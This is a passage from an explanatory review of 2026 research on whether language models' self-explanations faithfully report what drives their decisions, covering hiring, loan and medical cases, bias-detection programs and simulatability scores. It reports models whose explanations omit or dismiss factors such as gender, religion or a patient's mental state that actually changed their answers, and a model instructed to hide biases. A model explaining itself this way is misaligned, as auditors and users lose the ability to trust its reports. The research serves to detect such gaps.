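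The models nearly always answered that the original question couldn't be resolved, and the GPT models' explanations gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The researchers conclude that the mention of wealth helped trigger a cautious answer, probably because of safety training. GPT-3.5 also chose the man asking for help more than twice as often when he was the rich one.

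In a MedQA question, a young woman with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and Claude must choose her long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. The researchers measured these effects only by deleting concepts, not by altering them, because a small change to a clinical value could have medical implications that are hard to judge.

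*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. One of its objections is that tests can't reliably depend on two inputs being similar, because models are too sensitive to small differences. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. Matton and colleagues had the models explain themselves in every reply, so their results may not hold when the same models answer without explaining.

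### Unmentioned causes in newer models

Omissions are still common in later models. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Their program gives a language model 30 sample inputs and asks it which concepts might affect the decision. For each suggestion, it writes one version of an application that emphasises the concept and one that removes or reverses it. The program flags a concept if decisions differ significantly between the two versions and the model's written reasoning cites the concept in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

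In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points but cited gender too rarely to pass the test. Both Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications, a preference that earlier manual audits had not covered. To check the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to secretly follow particular biases, and the program detected 85 percent of them.

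Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often over 2,500 loan applications, and cited religion in 12.4 percent of the changed decisions. The 12.4 percent is hard to interpret because each version of an application got only one reply, and some decisions change by chance. If the researchers used the usual form of their significance test, the published numbers would mean that about 355 decisions changed, roughly 225 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were chance, along with an equal number in the other direction, religion would have decided only about 95 cases, or 26 percent of the total. A model that cited religion exactly when it mattered would then still fall below the 30 percent threshold. Claude's rate is about half of that 26 percent, so it probably did leave out a real influence, but a rate below the threshold doesn't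 establish this by itself.

Few of Grok 4.1 Fast's biases were flagged because its replies mention demographics so often. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5 percent of its ordinary replies, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. The program also counts a concept as cited when a reply dismisses it as irrelevant, so a model whose replies routinely deny a real influence could avoid being flagged.

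### Explanations that help with prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, and reach a more favourable conclusion. They object that changing one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues do, misses interactions between concepts. Their test pairs are real records, such as those of two heart patients, that differ in at most two features.

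A second language model sees the first answer and predicts the answer for the other record, once without the explanation and once with it. The score, normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the share of errors that the explanation removes, so an increase in accuracy from 80 to 84 percent gives a score of 20 percent. Across 7,000 pairs, 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11 and 37 percent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports a benefit for human readers, but its size depended on how the experimenters built the second question.

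Roughly nine tenths of the gain from explanations came from reasons that any capable model could have supplied. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The advantage of a model's own explanations was statistically significant in all five families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model's decisions that another model's explanations lack.

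In 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the genders were swapped.

These results are compatible with the biases that explanations leave out, because an explanation that correctly names a patient's most important symptoms will improve most predictions, and omitting a concept that changes 4 decisions in 100 will hardly lower the score. A model's explanations can help someone anticipate its answers, but an auditor looking for discrimination still has to vary gender and measure the effect.

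Researchers have also started to train models on this objective. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for mentioning inserted text if and only if the text changed its decision. The model can earn the reward by reporting its reasons more accurately or by changing how it decides, so a better score after training wouldn't necessarily mean it had become better at describing its original reasoning.

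### Scoring concepts that have no names

All these tests begin with a concept that a person or program can name, because whoever edits the text needs to know what to change. A dictionary feature doesn't come with instructions for editing the text, but researchers can still remove it and measure the effect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses this method to compare the sparse autoencoder features behind a model's written reasoning with those behind its direct answers. Across five models and four benchmarks, the two sets overlapped substantially, but the overlap neither established nor ruled out a strong effect on the answer, so the features had to be removed to measure it. Some of the shared features that affected the answer had descriptions that the written reasoning never mentioned.

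Removing a feature measures its effect inside the model. To score the feature against a change in the text, researchers would have to link it to that change. They could use some of LIBERTy's pairs to learn how a change of gender moves the learned coordinates, apply the same movement to a new CV, and compute the predicted change in output. They could then score the prediction with error distance and order-faithfulness as usual. The method must not see the activations for the second version of the new CV, because they already contain nearly everything that determines the new output.

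Such a test would not detect coordinates that mix gender with education, because moving several of them by the right amounts predicts the output as well as moving a pure gender coordinate. Researchers could detect the mixing by allowing each named change to move only one coordinate. They would then need pairs in which gender changes but education doesn't. The benchmark's generator could produce these by holding the consequences of gender fixed.

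Goyal and colleagues' encoder would need different data. It requires more behaviour classes than concepts, so researchers would have to divide the model's probabilities into at least nine classes to recover all eight concepts in the CVs. The benchmark also gives explanation methods only about 500 texts per dataset, while the encoder's earlier test used roughly 14,000 biographies, though GPT-4o could write more texts for the benchmark.

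A method that learns unnamed concepts might also find one that isn't on the benchmark's list, such as a preference for a certain style of personal statement. The existing pairs can't test this, because both versions in a pair share a template and a persona. Researchers could keep all eight concepts fixed, change the template, and check whether the model's output changes and whether the new feature predicts the size of the change.
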